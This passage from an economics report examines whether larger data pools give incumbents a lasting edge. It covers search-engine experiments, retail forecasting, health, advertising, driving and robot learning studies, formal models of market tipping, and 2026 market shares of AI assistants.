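Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment on why people use Google. In spring 2024, 2,354 desktop users in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's criteria and kept the extension for two months. Before the experiment, 96 percent of them used Google for most of their searches.

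The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to several groups:

- **Choice only.** These users had to choose a default search engine and got instructions for setting it. Bing's share of their searches rose from 0.7 to just 1.9 percent.
- **Two days on Bing.** These users could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, after which nobody reminded them to switch back. Bing's share was 73 percent during the two days and still 40 percent after four weeks.
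- **Two weeks on Bing.** These users could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default. About a third of those who switched chose to stay with Bing.

Most people in the first group chose Google when asked, which shows that the effort of changing a setting is not what keeps most people on it. The second group shows how readily people stay with a default once it is in place. In an exit survey of users who had stayed with Bing after the two-day offer, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble, while 38 percent said they wanted to keep using Bing.

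The third group's result suggests that people stay with Google partly because they are unfamiliar with Bing. Its members were given the same choice as the first group, but after using Bing for two weeks. In the exit survey, 66 percent of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected. The browser default therefore protects Google partly by keeping people from learning what the alternative is like.

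The experiment tested how much quality matters by having the extension secretly reverse the order of Bing's ordinary results for half of the users who had received the $10 two-week offer. The share of searches that led to a click on the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points, and users rated Bing lower for relevance. Yet the reversal reduced Bing's share by only 3.4 points when these users later chose an engine.

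That estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 9 points. Among people who had accepted an offer and used Bing without the reversal, Bing's share was a little over a third. A loss of 9 points would mean that bad rankings drove away about a quarter of the users Bing might have kept. The evidence suggests that users respond weakly to quality, but it does not rule out a moderate response.

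Even so, more data would do little for Bing's market share. Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate by 1.3 points, about a twelfth of the drop the reversal caused. If users respond in proportion, that would add about 0.3 points of market share among people who have tried Bing. With the court's data ratio and the strongest response consistent with the experiment, the gain is still only about 1.5 points.

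Allcott and colleagues used their results to simulate the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing:

| Simulated change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Bing gets Google's click data | 88.9% |
| Chrome users must choose an engine | 87.6% |
| Users know how good both engines are | 79.7% |
| Users also always pay attention and can switch at no cost | 75.8% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% |
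| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% |

The last change shifts market share the most, but it costs users an estimated $73 each per year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get around to switching back. In the model, 34 percent of users never reconsider their default. Even with all these obstacles removed, Google keeps about three-quarters of the market, so most users do prefer it.

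The experiment covered only desktop computers, and its participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general. The researchers disclose ties to both Microsoft and Google. Microsoft supplied the Bing logs, and three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has consulted for Google on litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. The findings do not uniformly favour either company. Google has long argued that returns to data are modest, while Microsoft would benefit from policies that exposed more people to Bing.

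### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Cliqz and Bing are at very different points on the curve. If Google has seen a query 10,000 times, Bing about 2,300 times and a small engine 10 times, the curve fitted to Bing's logs puts Bing 1.3 percentage points behind Google and the small engine more than 5 points behind. In the blind ratings, too, Bing was much closer to Google than Cliqz was.

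"Rare" also means something different in each study. Klein and colleagues counted searches by users of one piece of browser software. A query those users made once a week may reach Google many times a day. That would help explain why Google's ratings fell by only about 0.6 points between the most popular and the rarest queries, while Cliqz's fell by 1.4.

The studies also measured different things. Klein and colleagues studied only the quality of results, while Allcott and colleagues also studied whether quality would lead people to change engines. Better results do not attract people who never see them, and Klein and colleagues describe data sharing as necessary for competition but probably not sufficient.

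The weak response to reversed rankings does not show that a tiny engine could manage without data, because reversing the results still left the right page somewhere on the screen, whereas Cliqz sometimes had nothing to show. A new engine may need a lot of data before people will use it at all, even though doubling Bing's data a few more times would do little for Bing. In search, the data advantage therefore looks more like a barrier to small entrants than an explanation of Google's lead over Bing. Under a legal order to share search data, the same records would be worth far more to a small engine than to Microsoft.

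Google's own rise shows that an entrant can sometimes get past this barrier. According to Klein and colleagues, Google's original algorithm ranked pages by the links between them and used no click data, while Yahoo was still sorting websites by hand. Google began using click logs in 2001 and led the market by 2003.

### Language models as a substitute for clicks

Both measurements of what click data are worth come from before language models were common in search. The Cliqz experiment took place in 2020, and the Bing logs end in January 2023, a month before Microsoft added a version of ChatGPT to Bing.

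Klein and colleagues treat that addition as a test of whether data or algorithms matter more. Microsoft had in effect made a huge investment in Bing's algorithm, yet global market shares barely moved between May 2022 and September 2024. They take this as a sign of how much data matter. But the field experiment suggests another explanation, that most Google users did not try Bing and so could not notice any improvement. Among Bing's existing users, 29 percent gave its AI features as a reason for using it, while 9 percent of Google users said the same about Google.

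A more direct test is whether a language model can replace clicks in training a ranking algorithm. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained some ranking models on real users' clicks and others on relevance labels written by Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. They used one public dataset and one from Baidu, the Chinese search company where three of the researchers work.

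Clicks gave better rankings for common queries, while the language model's labels did better for queries of middle and low frequency. Yu and colleagues plausibly suggest that a language model can judge whether a page matches a query even if nobody has ever searched for it, but is worse at judging which of several relevant pages people trust and find useful. Clicks show this only when there are enough of them. Training on both kinds of data improved results at every level of popularity.

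This is important because Cliqz fell behind on rare queries. The labels are also cheap. Yu and colleagues labelled about 2.6 million pairs of queries and pages in 7.6 hours on eight chips, which costs about $50 at the rental price they quote. Common queries still need clicks, but even Cliqz had nearly enough clicks for those.

Language models have therefore probably reduced the value of a large click log, although this experiment does not show by how much. It did not test whether a small engine with such labels could match Google. The language model also judged only pages that an established search engine had already picked out, and it received them in that engine's order, which Yu and colleagues expected to improve the labels. A new engine would lack this help and would first have to find good candidate pages for each rare query itself.

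## Retail, medicine, advertising and robots: returns to data in other fields

Search engines mainly lack data on rare queries, but other fields lack different kinds of data. A retailer may stock millions of products but have only a few weeks of sales data for many of them, and a clinic may see thousands of patients but know little about each one. Studies in these fields show which kinds of extra data help.

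### Amazon's sales forecasts

Amazon forecasts each product's weekly sales up to a year ahead, and its automated purchasing system relies on those forecasts. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) compared about five years of forecasts with actual sales in 36 product lines, from books to shoes.

They looked at two ways Amazon's data grow, through more products in a category (N) and through more weeks of sales history for each product (T). In their statistical model, the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, a two-part version of the 1/√n rule. Data on many products help reveal patterns the products share, such as seasons and fashions, and a long history shows how strongly each product responds to those patterns.

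Because the two terms are added, plenty of one kind of data cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose a category has 10,000 products with 25 weeks of history each, and both terms have equal weight. The sum is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. A hundred times as many products would lower it only to 0.201, while another 75 weeks of history would lower it to 0.11.

The measurements broadly agree. The researchers followed a random sample of 6,079 electronics products over 234 weeks. They counted a forecast error as "big" if it was among the largest 30 percent. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of a big error, compared with products that had at most 20 weeks of history.

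| Weeks of history | Ignoring general improvement over time | Allowing for it week by week |
|---|---|---|
| 21–58 | −5.9 | −1.7 |
| 59–99 | −9.8 | −1.9 |
| 100–148 | −16.7 | −3.1 |
| 149–199 | −26.5 | −4.7 |
| 200–278 | −34.2 | −4.7 |

The columns differ because Amazon was improving its forecasting models while its products' histories were getting longer. The middle column shows the gain from longer histories if they caused all of the improvement, and the right-hand column shows the gain if they caused very little of it. Bajari and colleagues think the true gain is somewhere between the two. In the right-hand column, the gain levels off after about three years.

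Adding more products hardly improved the forecasts. After the same week-by-week adjustment, big errors in electronics were 1 to 8 percentage points more likely in categories with over 200 products than in smaller ones, though most differences were too small to distinguish from zero. In a few other product lines, including clothing and shoes, forecasts improved at first and then levelled off. Amazon's forecasting team does not train on all its data, and often sees additional products as an engineering burden.

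This is good evidence against a feedback loop in which a wider range of products improves forecasts and so attracts more customers. It is weaker evidence against a loop driven by sales volume. The researchers argue that selling more of each product does not make forecasts more accurate in percentage terms, but this follows from their assumption that random swings grow in proportion to sales. If customers instead buy independently of one another, weekly sales will typically vary by about 10 percent for a product that sells 100 units a week and by about 100 percent for one that sells a single unit. The larger retailer's sales would then be easier to forecast.

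A late entrant's prospects look fairly good. Old sales figures lose their value as demand changes, and in many product lines at least half the products enter or leave within a year, so Amazon itself must repeatedly start again. But the study compares large and small categories within Amazon, not Amazon with a small shop. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, Suzuki also worked there, and the other two authors did the research as Amazon contractors. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

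### Health data: more facts about the same people

Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Economies of scope in data aggregation*, tested the value of knowing more about each person. They linked a Dutch household survey to national prescription records, which gave them 807 variables and 22,792 rows. They trained models to predict how healthy people said they felt and how much health problems had hindered their activities. They kept the number of rows fixed and added randomly chosen variables in steps of 5 percent of the total.

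The models scored an average of 48 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Each 1 percent increase in the number of variables raised the score by 0.087 to 0.132 percent, so doubling the variables would raise it by about 6 to 10 percent, from 48 to between 51 and 53.

Adding variables helped more when they were less correlated with each other. When the researchers dropped one variable from every pair with a correlation above 0.5, a 1 percent increase in the number of variables raised the score by 0.114 percent. When they did this only for pairs with a correlation above 0.9, the gain was 0.069 percent. Accuracy fell slightly when they used five years of records instead of two, probably because people's answers changed little from year to year.

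Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues also report increasing returns until a model has about 69 percent of the variables, and diminishing returns after that. The evidence for increasing returns is weak. In their simplest model, adding 1 percent more variables yields a gain of 0.112 percent in the lowest quarter of the range and 0.132 percent in the third. That difference is well within the margin of error, and in their most detailed model the gain is largest in the lowest quarter. Even if the rise were real, each additional variable would add less than the one before, because 1 percent of a larger set is more variables. The results therefore support economies of scope, but with diminishing returns.

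These findings may not apply to diagnosis, since both outcomes were people's own judgements of their health. The researchers also tried to predict chronic lung disease and the use of respiratory medicine, but could not get reliable estimates because of statistical problems. Four of the seven authors work at Centerdata, which runs the survey, and two at the European Commission, which makes policy on data sharing.

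No single company had to own all the data to produce these gains. The team matched the records inside the Dutch statistics office's secure computing system, using only data from people who had consented. The team suggests that shared rights of use could let society benefit from large data pools without giving one party control of them.

### Advertising: knowing who the user is

Advertisers also have to choose between tracking more people and learning more about each one. In *Returns to Data*, Ullrich, Hannane and colleagues (2024) used browsing records to test how well web trackers can predict consumers' profiles. They found diminishing returns to both the number of users and the number of websites tracked, but adding demographic data improved the predictions considerably. They argue that this may give Google, Facebook and Amazon an advantage, because those companies' other services let them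 combine such data on a large scale.

Evidence on advertising revenue fits this finding. According to *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, a user ID is the most valuable kind of tracking data for publishers, while browsing history adds only a little. An ID also lets a company link one set of records to another.

A newcomer can buy profiles, but they may not be worth the price. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues describe field experiments by Neumann and colleagues (2018) in which purchased profiles improved targeting but were usually a poor investment because they were expensive and inaccurate.

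More records can keep improving predictions even when a dataset is already very large. Bajari and colleagues discuss a study of online content and banking data by Junqué de Fortuny and colleagues (2013), in which predictions were in some cases still improving beyond 500 million data entries, though with signs of diminishing returns. Very detailed records of behaviour may contain so many rare combinations that large pools keep an advantage for longer.

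### Driving

Self-driving car companies have to pay to put vehicles on the road to collect their data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. They trained 84 models to predict from five seconds of traffic how the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds.

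As computing power grew, the driving models' error fell along a power law toward a floor. But the researchers increased model size and data along with computing power, so this comes closer to measuring returns to scale than the marginal return to data. In their fit, making the best use of ten times as much computing power takes about 2.8 times as many training examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so they needed far more data for their size. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so it takes many miles to capture the unusual moments.

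Lower prediction error also meant better driving in simulation. The car failed fewer scenarios as computing power grew. A failure meant that it crashed or drove a much longer or shorter distance than a human driver had.

The team also tested a cheaper source of data. A Waymo car records the movements of everyone around it, so the researchers trained models only on other road users and tested how well they predicted the Waymo car's path. Ten observed miles were worth two to three miles of a human driving the car. However, Waymo's own sensors recorded this traffic, so the result does not show that a company without a fleet could rely on other footage.

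Baniodeh and colleagues all worked at Waymo when they did the research. They did not test how well a rival with a tenth of the data would do, or whether miles from a new city help more than extra miles from a familiar one.

### Robots: new places or more repetitions

Research on smaller robots has directly tested the value of data from new places. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from an online game in which the public steers real sidewalk robots. After cleaning, the data covered 4,565 hours in 161 locations across 35 countries. The researchers tested their models over 125 kilometres in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana.

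Doubling the number of training locations cut navigation failures by about 15 percent, while more recordings from the same locations soon stopped helping. At that rate, halving the failures would take about 19 times as many locations. A model trained on a large dataset that excluded the test sites needed 0.86 human interventions per 100 metres, compared with 1.86 for models trained only on 25 hours of data from each site. One of the local models failed completely for unknown reasons, which makes the gap look larger. Adding the local data to the large dataset also helped, reducing interventions to 0.67 per 100 metres.

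*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports a similar result for robot arms. Researchers in China recorded people using hand-held grippers to do simple tasks, such as pouring water, in up to 32 environments, each with a different object. The robots' performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects, but extra demonstrations in each environment added little after about 50. For two further tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90 percent of the time in unfamiliar places.

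Near-perfect performance would require data from far more environments. For the task of placing a computer mouse on its pad, 32 environments were enough to reach 93 percent of the maximum score. The researchers predict that reaching 99 percent would take 1,191, about 37 times as many. A small entrant could therefore build a convincing demonstration with relatively little data and still be far from a dependable product.

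Robots that can do many tasks need more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, which collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings with hand-held grippers. To measure the returns, its researchers pretrained versions of the model on different shares of a 20,000-hour subset, trained them all further on the same robot data, and tested them on four tasks in unfamiliar rooms:

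| Hours of pretraining recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (November 2026), which used 200 to 3,000 hours of robot data, each doubling of the data raised success in unfamiliar settings by about the same amount. Returns clearly diminish, but they had not run out at 3,000 hours. More hours probably also meant more places and objects, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of volume from that of variety.

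Studies that separate the amount of data from its variety generally find that variety matters more. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes an experiment that spread a fixed amount of data over 3 to 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location model performed almost as well as one trained in the test homes. The review *Physical AI* (2026) calls the advantage of diversity over volume the most consistent finding in this research, but adds that controlled studies are still rare.

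More varied training data does not always help robots. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training in more scenes raised success in new scenes by up to 36.5 percentage points, but the gain did not carry over to new objects. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), which used simulated training data, more demonstrations helped real robots even when variety stayed the same, but more types of object helped only in simulation. Variety may not make a robot more precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats precision as largely independent of breadth, and notes that a robot that copes well with new situations can still be limited by its manipulation data.

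Robotics companies mostly have to pay people to create their data, so newcomers need money more than access to an incumbent's records. The sums may be large, since *Physical AI* reports that the company Generalist AI has more than 270,000 hours of manipulation data. Video of people at work may be a cheaper source. In *EgoScale* (2026), prediction error fell steadily as the logarithm of the hours of such video rose, and robots trained on more of it performed better.

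A newcomer can also build on a model that someone else trained. Xiaomi said it would release its model for download. With an average of nine hours of new data per task, the model succeeded in 75 percent of trials on four new tasks, compared with 40 percent for a rival model. Each task had only ten trials, however. If companies keep releasing such models, newcomers will get much of the benefit of large datasets without owning them.

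### When the state supplies the data

Face recognition in China shows how a government can create a data advantage. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied contracts between Chinese public security agencies and face-recognition firms. These contracts can give a firm access to surveillance video it could not collect itself. The firm can then reuse the data, or the algorithms it trains on them, in commercial products.

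The researchers estimated how much video each agency could collect, then compared firms' software output before and after they won contracts with data-rich or data-poor agencies. Firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. Both kinds of contract bring revenue and a government customer, so this comparison isolates the effect of data better than comparing contractors with all other firms would.

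The study measures how much software the firms produced, not its accuracy, so it does not provide a learning curve. It does show that a government's decision can prevent rivals from obtaining equivalent data, which is claim 4 in the chain. The same government could weaken the advantage by giving more firms access to the data.

### Where a late entrant could catch up

In most of these fields, the gains from adding more data of the same kind run out much sooner than the gains from adding something new, such as another fact about a patient or another place for a robot to work, so the size of a pool is a poor guide to the advantage it gives. The last column of the table is an inference from the measurements, because none of these studies followed a late entrant trying to catch up with an incumbent.

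| Field | What the researchers varied | Shape of the returns | Could a late entrant catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail forecasts | Products per category, weeks of history | Nearly flat for products, usually diminishing for history | Probably, within a few years |
| Health predictions | Variables about the same people | Diminishing | Yes, with access to linked records or perhaps a place in a hospital federation |
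| Advertising profiles | Users, websites, demographic data | Diminishing for users and websites, with a large gain from demographics | Difficult without a way to identify users |
| Driving | Computing power, model size and data together | Power law with a floor | Unclear, and probably only with a large fleet |
| Sidewalk robots | Locations, hours per location | Power law for locations, early plateau for hours | Yes, by collecting data in many places |
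| Robot arms | Environments, objects, demonstrations, total hours | Usually a power law for variety and a plateau for repetition | Yes for simple tasks, at greater cost for general skills |
| Face recognition | Contracts with data-rich or data-poor agencies | Not measured | Only if the state grants access |

There is the least evidence about the cases that matter most. Amazon, Waymo and Xiaomi each supplied the data for the study of their own systems, and their employees did much or all of the work. The sidewalk study and the Chinese experiments with hand-held grippers received some public funding and used data that an outsider could buy or collect. Independent researchers mostly study data that newcomers can also get, so their results may make catching up look easier than it is in fields where the important data are private.

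## How a small lead in quality becomes a large share of the market

The second claim in the chain is that a better model wins customers. How many it wins depends on the learning curve and on how strongly customers respond to quality. The two invented firms from earlier have error rates of 5.0 and 5.3 percent. If they start with equal shares and each tenth of a percentage point of accuracy moves one customer in a hundred, the more accurate firm gets 53 percent of the market. If every customer picks the more accurate product, that firm gets the whole market.

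Search users responded only weakly to worse results, so search is closer to the first case. The best-known economic models of data and market power assume something closer to the second.

### When user data make innovation cheaper

In the model that Prüfer and Schottmüller built, two firms take turns to improve their products. Users pay nothing, and each firm earns revenue in proportion to its share of them. That share depends on the firm's lead in quality, Δ, and the cost of an improvement x depends on the share:

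share = (1 + Δ) / 2

cost = γx²/2 + αx × (1 − share)

Here γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to innovate, and α (alpha) measures how much user data help. A firm with more users has more data, so the second part of its cost is smaller.

Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5 and each firm looks only at its profit this turn. One more unit of quality brings half a unit of market share, so a firm keeps investing until the next unit would cost 0.5. That works out at an improvement equal to half its current share. A leader that starts with 60 percent of users then takes the whole market in five turns:

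| Turn | Who invests | Quality added | Leader's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leader | 0.30 | 75% |
| 2 | Challenger | 0.13 | 69% |
| 3 | Leader | 0.34 | 86% |
| 4 | Challenger | 0.07 | 82% |
| 5 | Leader | 0.35 | 100% |
| 6 | Challenger | 0 | 100% |

If user data did not matter (α = 0), each firm would add 0.5 at every turn. The leader's share would swing between 85 and 60 percent indefinitely, and both products would keep improving. When user data does matter, innovation stops after the fifth turn. The challenger has no users, and without their data innovation is too expensive. The leader has no remaining competition, so it has no reason to innovate.

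With these numbers, if the starting shares are closer than about 56 to 44, whichever firm invests first takes the market, even if its product is worse.

Firms that care about future profits behave similarly. In one of Prüfer and Schottmüller's simulations, the leader extends its lead until the challenger gives up, then stops investing for good. The leader's user data keep growing, but they serve only to deter the challenger, because they would let the leader match any improvement at lower cost. Klein and colleagues add that investors would foresee this and refuse to fund the challenger.

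Dominance in one market can also spread to another. Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets "connected" if user data from one help improve the product in the other. For instance, a firm that dominates search could use its user data to enter travel booking with lower innovation costs than the companies already there.

All this depends on the advantage of having more users never diminishing. In the cost formula, going from 90 to 100 percent of users helps as much as going from 50 to 60 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the learning curves in most fields. Prüfer and Schottmüller accept that if quality had an upper limit, a smaller firm that kept some users would catch up as the leader approached that limit.

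### Learning from all customers or from one

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models firms that compete on price and can learn only a limited amount from their customers. The customers are all alike, so one firm sells to everybody in each period. A product's value is its standalone value plus the value added by what the firm has learned from past customers.

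Suppose an incumbent has learned all it can, which makes its product worth an extra $10 per period to each customer. An entrant has learned nothing, so it seems to need a product that is $10 better to start with. If the entrant won the market, its learning would be worth $6 after one period, $9 after two and $10 after three or more.

The entrant needs far less, because it can sell at a loss while it learns. Hagiu and Wright show that the comparison depends on each firm's average learning value over time, with later periods counting for less. If a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, the incumbent's average is $10 and the entrant's is $8.56. The entrant therefore wins if its product is at least $1.44 better before any learning. With a $2 advantage, it would sell $8 below cost in the first period and $2 below cost in the second, then earn $1 in the third and $2 in every later one.

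How much better the entrant's product must be depends heavily on patience. If a dollar next period is worth only 50 cents today, the product must be $6.13 better. The model leaves out the difficulty of raising money to cover the early losses, so in practice a data advantage may protect incumbents mainly from rivals without rich backers.

So far the example leaves open whose data improve the product. Hagiu and Wright distinguish two cases:

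- **Across-user learning.** Data from some customers improve the product for others. Google Maps uses many drivers' movements to predict traffic for all of them.
- **Within-user learning.** Data from one customer improve the product for that customer only. A Nest thermostat learns when one household likes the heating on.

The entrant needs the same $1.44 advantage in both cases, but the incumbent's profits differ greatly. Suppose the two products are equally good before learning, so the incumbent keeps the market. With across-user learning, one customer's switch doesn't improve the entrant's product, so the incumbent can charge $10 above cost in every period, which is worth $100 per customer today. With within-user learning, a customer who switches can train the entrant's product without help from other customers and soon have something nearly as good. To prevent switching, the incumbent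 must give up most of its margin, and its profit falls to $14.41 per customer.

Within-user learning helps keep existing customers, since leaving means starting again with a product that has no data on them. But it does nothing to attract new customers, who have no history with either firm. The argument for the largest pool relies on a self-reinforcing loop, which requires across-user learning. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article published by the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright warn that people often assume every product that learns has this loop, and so overestimate how strongly data lock customers in.

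Customers' expectations about each other can further strengthen an incumbent's position. Online products often improve while people are using them, so customers have to guess which one others will choose. In the $10 example, an entrant needs a $0.49 advantage if customers settle on the product that is best for them as a group, but $1.44 if they expect everyone to stay with the incumbent. Hagiu and Wright also show that a product with both kinds of learning creates this problem even when it is free and users can leave at any time. Their example is search engines, and another would be an assistant that remembers each user's past conversations and also trains on everyone's.

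### When a model sets a floor under workers' output

He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, leave user data aside and ask how a small lead in capability affects competition. In their model, each worker can do every task up to some level of difficulty. An AI model also has such a level, and a worker who uses it can do any task that either could do alone. The AI therefore makes workers below its level as productive as it is, and adds nothing for experts above that level.

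Suppose a worker who could do every task would produce $1,000 a month. The leading AI can do 62 percent of the tasks and its rival 60 percent, and each costs $50 a month per customer to run. If the rival charges only that $50, a low-skilled worker who uses it produces $600 and keeps $550. The leader can charge just under $70 and leave the worker with slightly more than $550. Every worker who would produce less than $550 unaided then buys the leader's product, and the rival sells nothing.

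The leader can charge more than its rival and still take 100 percent of the market, because customers compare the value of the output minus its price. But its margin is only $20 per customer, the value of the two-point gap. A firm can thus hold an entire market while competition from the runner-up keeps the leader's prices low.

The rival cannot survive by serving a niche, because all low-skilled workers gain exactly the same from each product. If two models are equally good, competition pushes their prices down to cost. Neither firm then recovers what it spent on training, so each has a reason to spend a little more to get ahead. He, Yang and Zhao expect today's variety of models to shrink eventually to a few frontier models. They report that the leader can still shut out its rival when they relax the strict floor, though in some cases it must sell a cheap second model alongside its best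 one.

The result depends on the model's assumption that running costs are equal. If the rival could run its AI for $25 a month, it could leave workers with $575. The leader, selling at its cost of $50, could leave them with at most $570 and would lose the whole market. A slightly worse AI can therefore win if it is much cheaper to run. The model also treats AI only as a tool for workers, so it does not cover agents that do whole jobs by themselves.

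### Why good data may be worth most at the frontier

The second layer of the paper concerns the market for training data. He, Yang and Zhao link the two layers with a simplified scaling law:

share of tasks the AI cannot do = 1 / (C + 1)^b

C is spending on computing power and b is the quality of the data. Better data reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, and the saving is the most a developer would pay for them. The table compares free, ordinary data (b = 1) with better data (b = 1.25):

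| Tasks the AI can do | Computing cost, ordinary data | Computing cost, better data | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 (26%) |
| 90% | 9 | 5.3 | 3.7 (41%) |
| 99% | 99 | 39 | 60 (61%) |
| 99.9% | 999 | 250 | 749 (75%) |

The same dataset is worth almost 3,000 times as much to a developer aiming for 99.9 percent as to one aiming for 50 percent. Combined with the first layer, this could favour concentration, because a slight lead wins the market and good data are the cheapest way to gain that lead. He, Yang and Zhao think it explains why developers have moved from indiscriminate web scraping toward expensive, curated datasets.

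Part of the steepness comes from the formula's assumption that better data change the exponent. If better data instead saved a constant 26 percent of the computing cost, the last saving in the table would be 259 rather than 749, and data would take the same share of the budget at every level. The experiments on training recipes described earlier found roughly constant percentage gains, although they varied the training method, not the quality of the data.

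The paper's most original claim is that AI developers can judge the quality of a dataset better than its seller can, the reverse of the textbook used-car market, where the seller knows more than the buyer. A developer can train small models on a sample of the data and measure how much it helps, while a publisher or archive usually lacks the computing power to do so. The paper's model assumes the extreme case, in which developers see the quality of every dataset perfectly.

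Suppose half of all datasets are good and worth $10 million to a developer, while the rest are worth $2 million. Each seller guesses which kind it owns and is right 70 percent of the time. A seller who thinks its data are poor still sees a 30 percent chance that they are good, so it asks for the expected value, $4.4 million. If the data are good, the developer gains $5.6 million. About 15 percent of sellers have good data but think they are poor, so a developer choosing among 20 sellers can expect to find three such bargains.

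A lone seller who faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer receives even less, only the cost of supplying the data. He, Yang and Zhao warn that underpaying sellers could eventually reduce the supply of good data, and suggest independent quality certification as a remedy.

The model has only one buyer, so it does not show that the leading developer gains an edge over its closest rivals. If several developers could run the same tests, they would bid up the price of an exclusive licence, or could all buy the same data under non-exclusive licences, which are more common. Small developers that cannot afford the tests are the most likely to lose out.

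### Market shares of AI assistants in 2026

AI assistants are a natural test of these predictions, but estimates of their market share vary widely depending on what each source counts. The website figures in the table come from Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). The user figures are Sensor Tower estimates reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The session figures come from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), and the survey is Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

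| What the source counts | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | May 2026 | about 53% | 27–28% | not given here |
| Monthly users | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website and app sessions, six services | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
| US adults who ever use it | February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |

The first and third rows both draw on Similarweb data, so much of the gap between them probably comes from phone apps. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* found that AI use looks four to five times larger when apps are counted as well as websites. ChatGPT's users also seem to open it far more often than users of other assistants open theirs. The six services exclude the AI answers inside Google's search results, which appear on nearly four in ten US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing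 and filling with ads*.

Sessions are the most relevant measure for a data feedback loop because they are closest to the amount of data each company collects. ChatGPT has at least eight times as many sessions as any rival in the comparison. If learning across users were strong and lasting, this lead should have kept growing.

Over the past year or so, the chatbot market mostly did not tip toward its leader. ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from about 76 percent in June 2025 to 53 percent in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9 percent to 27 or 28 percent. ChatGPT's sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model predicts the opposite for a leader with three-quarters of the market. But ChatGPT's sessions began rising again in July 2026, and a year is a short time in which to rule out tipping.

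The prediction that the best model takes all low-skilled users fits the market less well, because several assistants each have hundreds of millions of users. One reason may be that people use them for different things. Fortune (2026) reports data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that one in five AI users has more than one app, and that Claude has fewer users than its rivals but leads in engagement. Fortune also reports that OpenAI is losing consumers to Gemini and facing Anthropic's momentum among businesses. He, Yang and Zhao's model includes only one kind of ability, so it cannot produce assistants that specialize in different uses. The main assistants also have free versions, which leaves the leader little room to undercut rivals on price.

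The market is nonetheless concentrated. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter. An industry with three large firms is far from both monopoly and open competition.

Low switching costs and falling prices are often cited as evidence against tipping, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. Low switching costs let users leave a dominant firm, but they also let users switch quickly to whichever product is slightly better, which is how the market tips in two of the three models. Falling prices are equally ambiguous. Hagiu and Wright's entrant sells below cost to win the market and profit later, and He, Yang and Zhao's leader keeps its price low only because a close rival exists. It would be more informative to know whether the leader could raise its prices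 after a rival fell behind.

### Whether users make assistants better

The data feedback loop works only if a better product attracts more use and more use improves the product. Market shares are evidence only about the first condition, and even there they cannot separate the effect of quality from the effects of habit, advertising or a place on the phone's home screen.

None of the three models provides the missing measurement. Prüfer and Schottmüller assume that user data make innovation cheaper, and Hagiu and Wright assume that products learn from customers. He, Yang and Zhao study data that developers buy before training, so the market in their model can tip without any feedback from users.

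*From Data Myths to Data Reality*, an article from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that data network effects in general have little empirical support. It uses the writing assistant Grammarly to illustrate how they might work. Users accept or correct its suggestions, and the company uses those reactions to improve suggestions for everyone. This is a plausible case of across-user learning, but the article gives no figure for how much the product improved.

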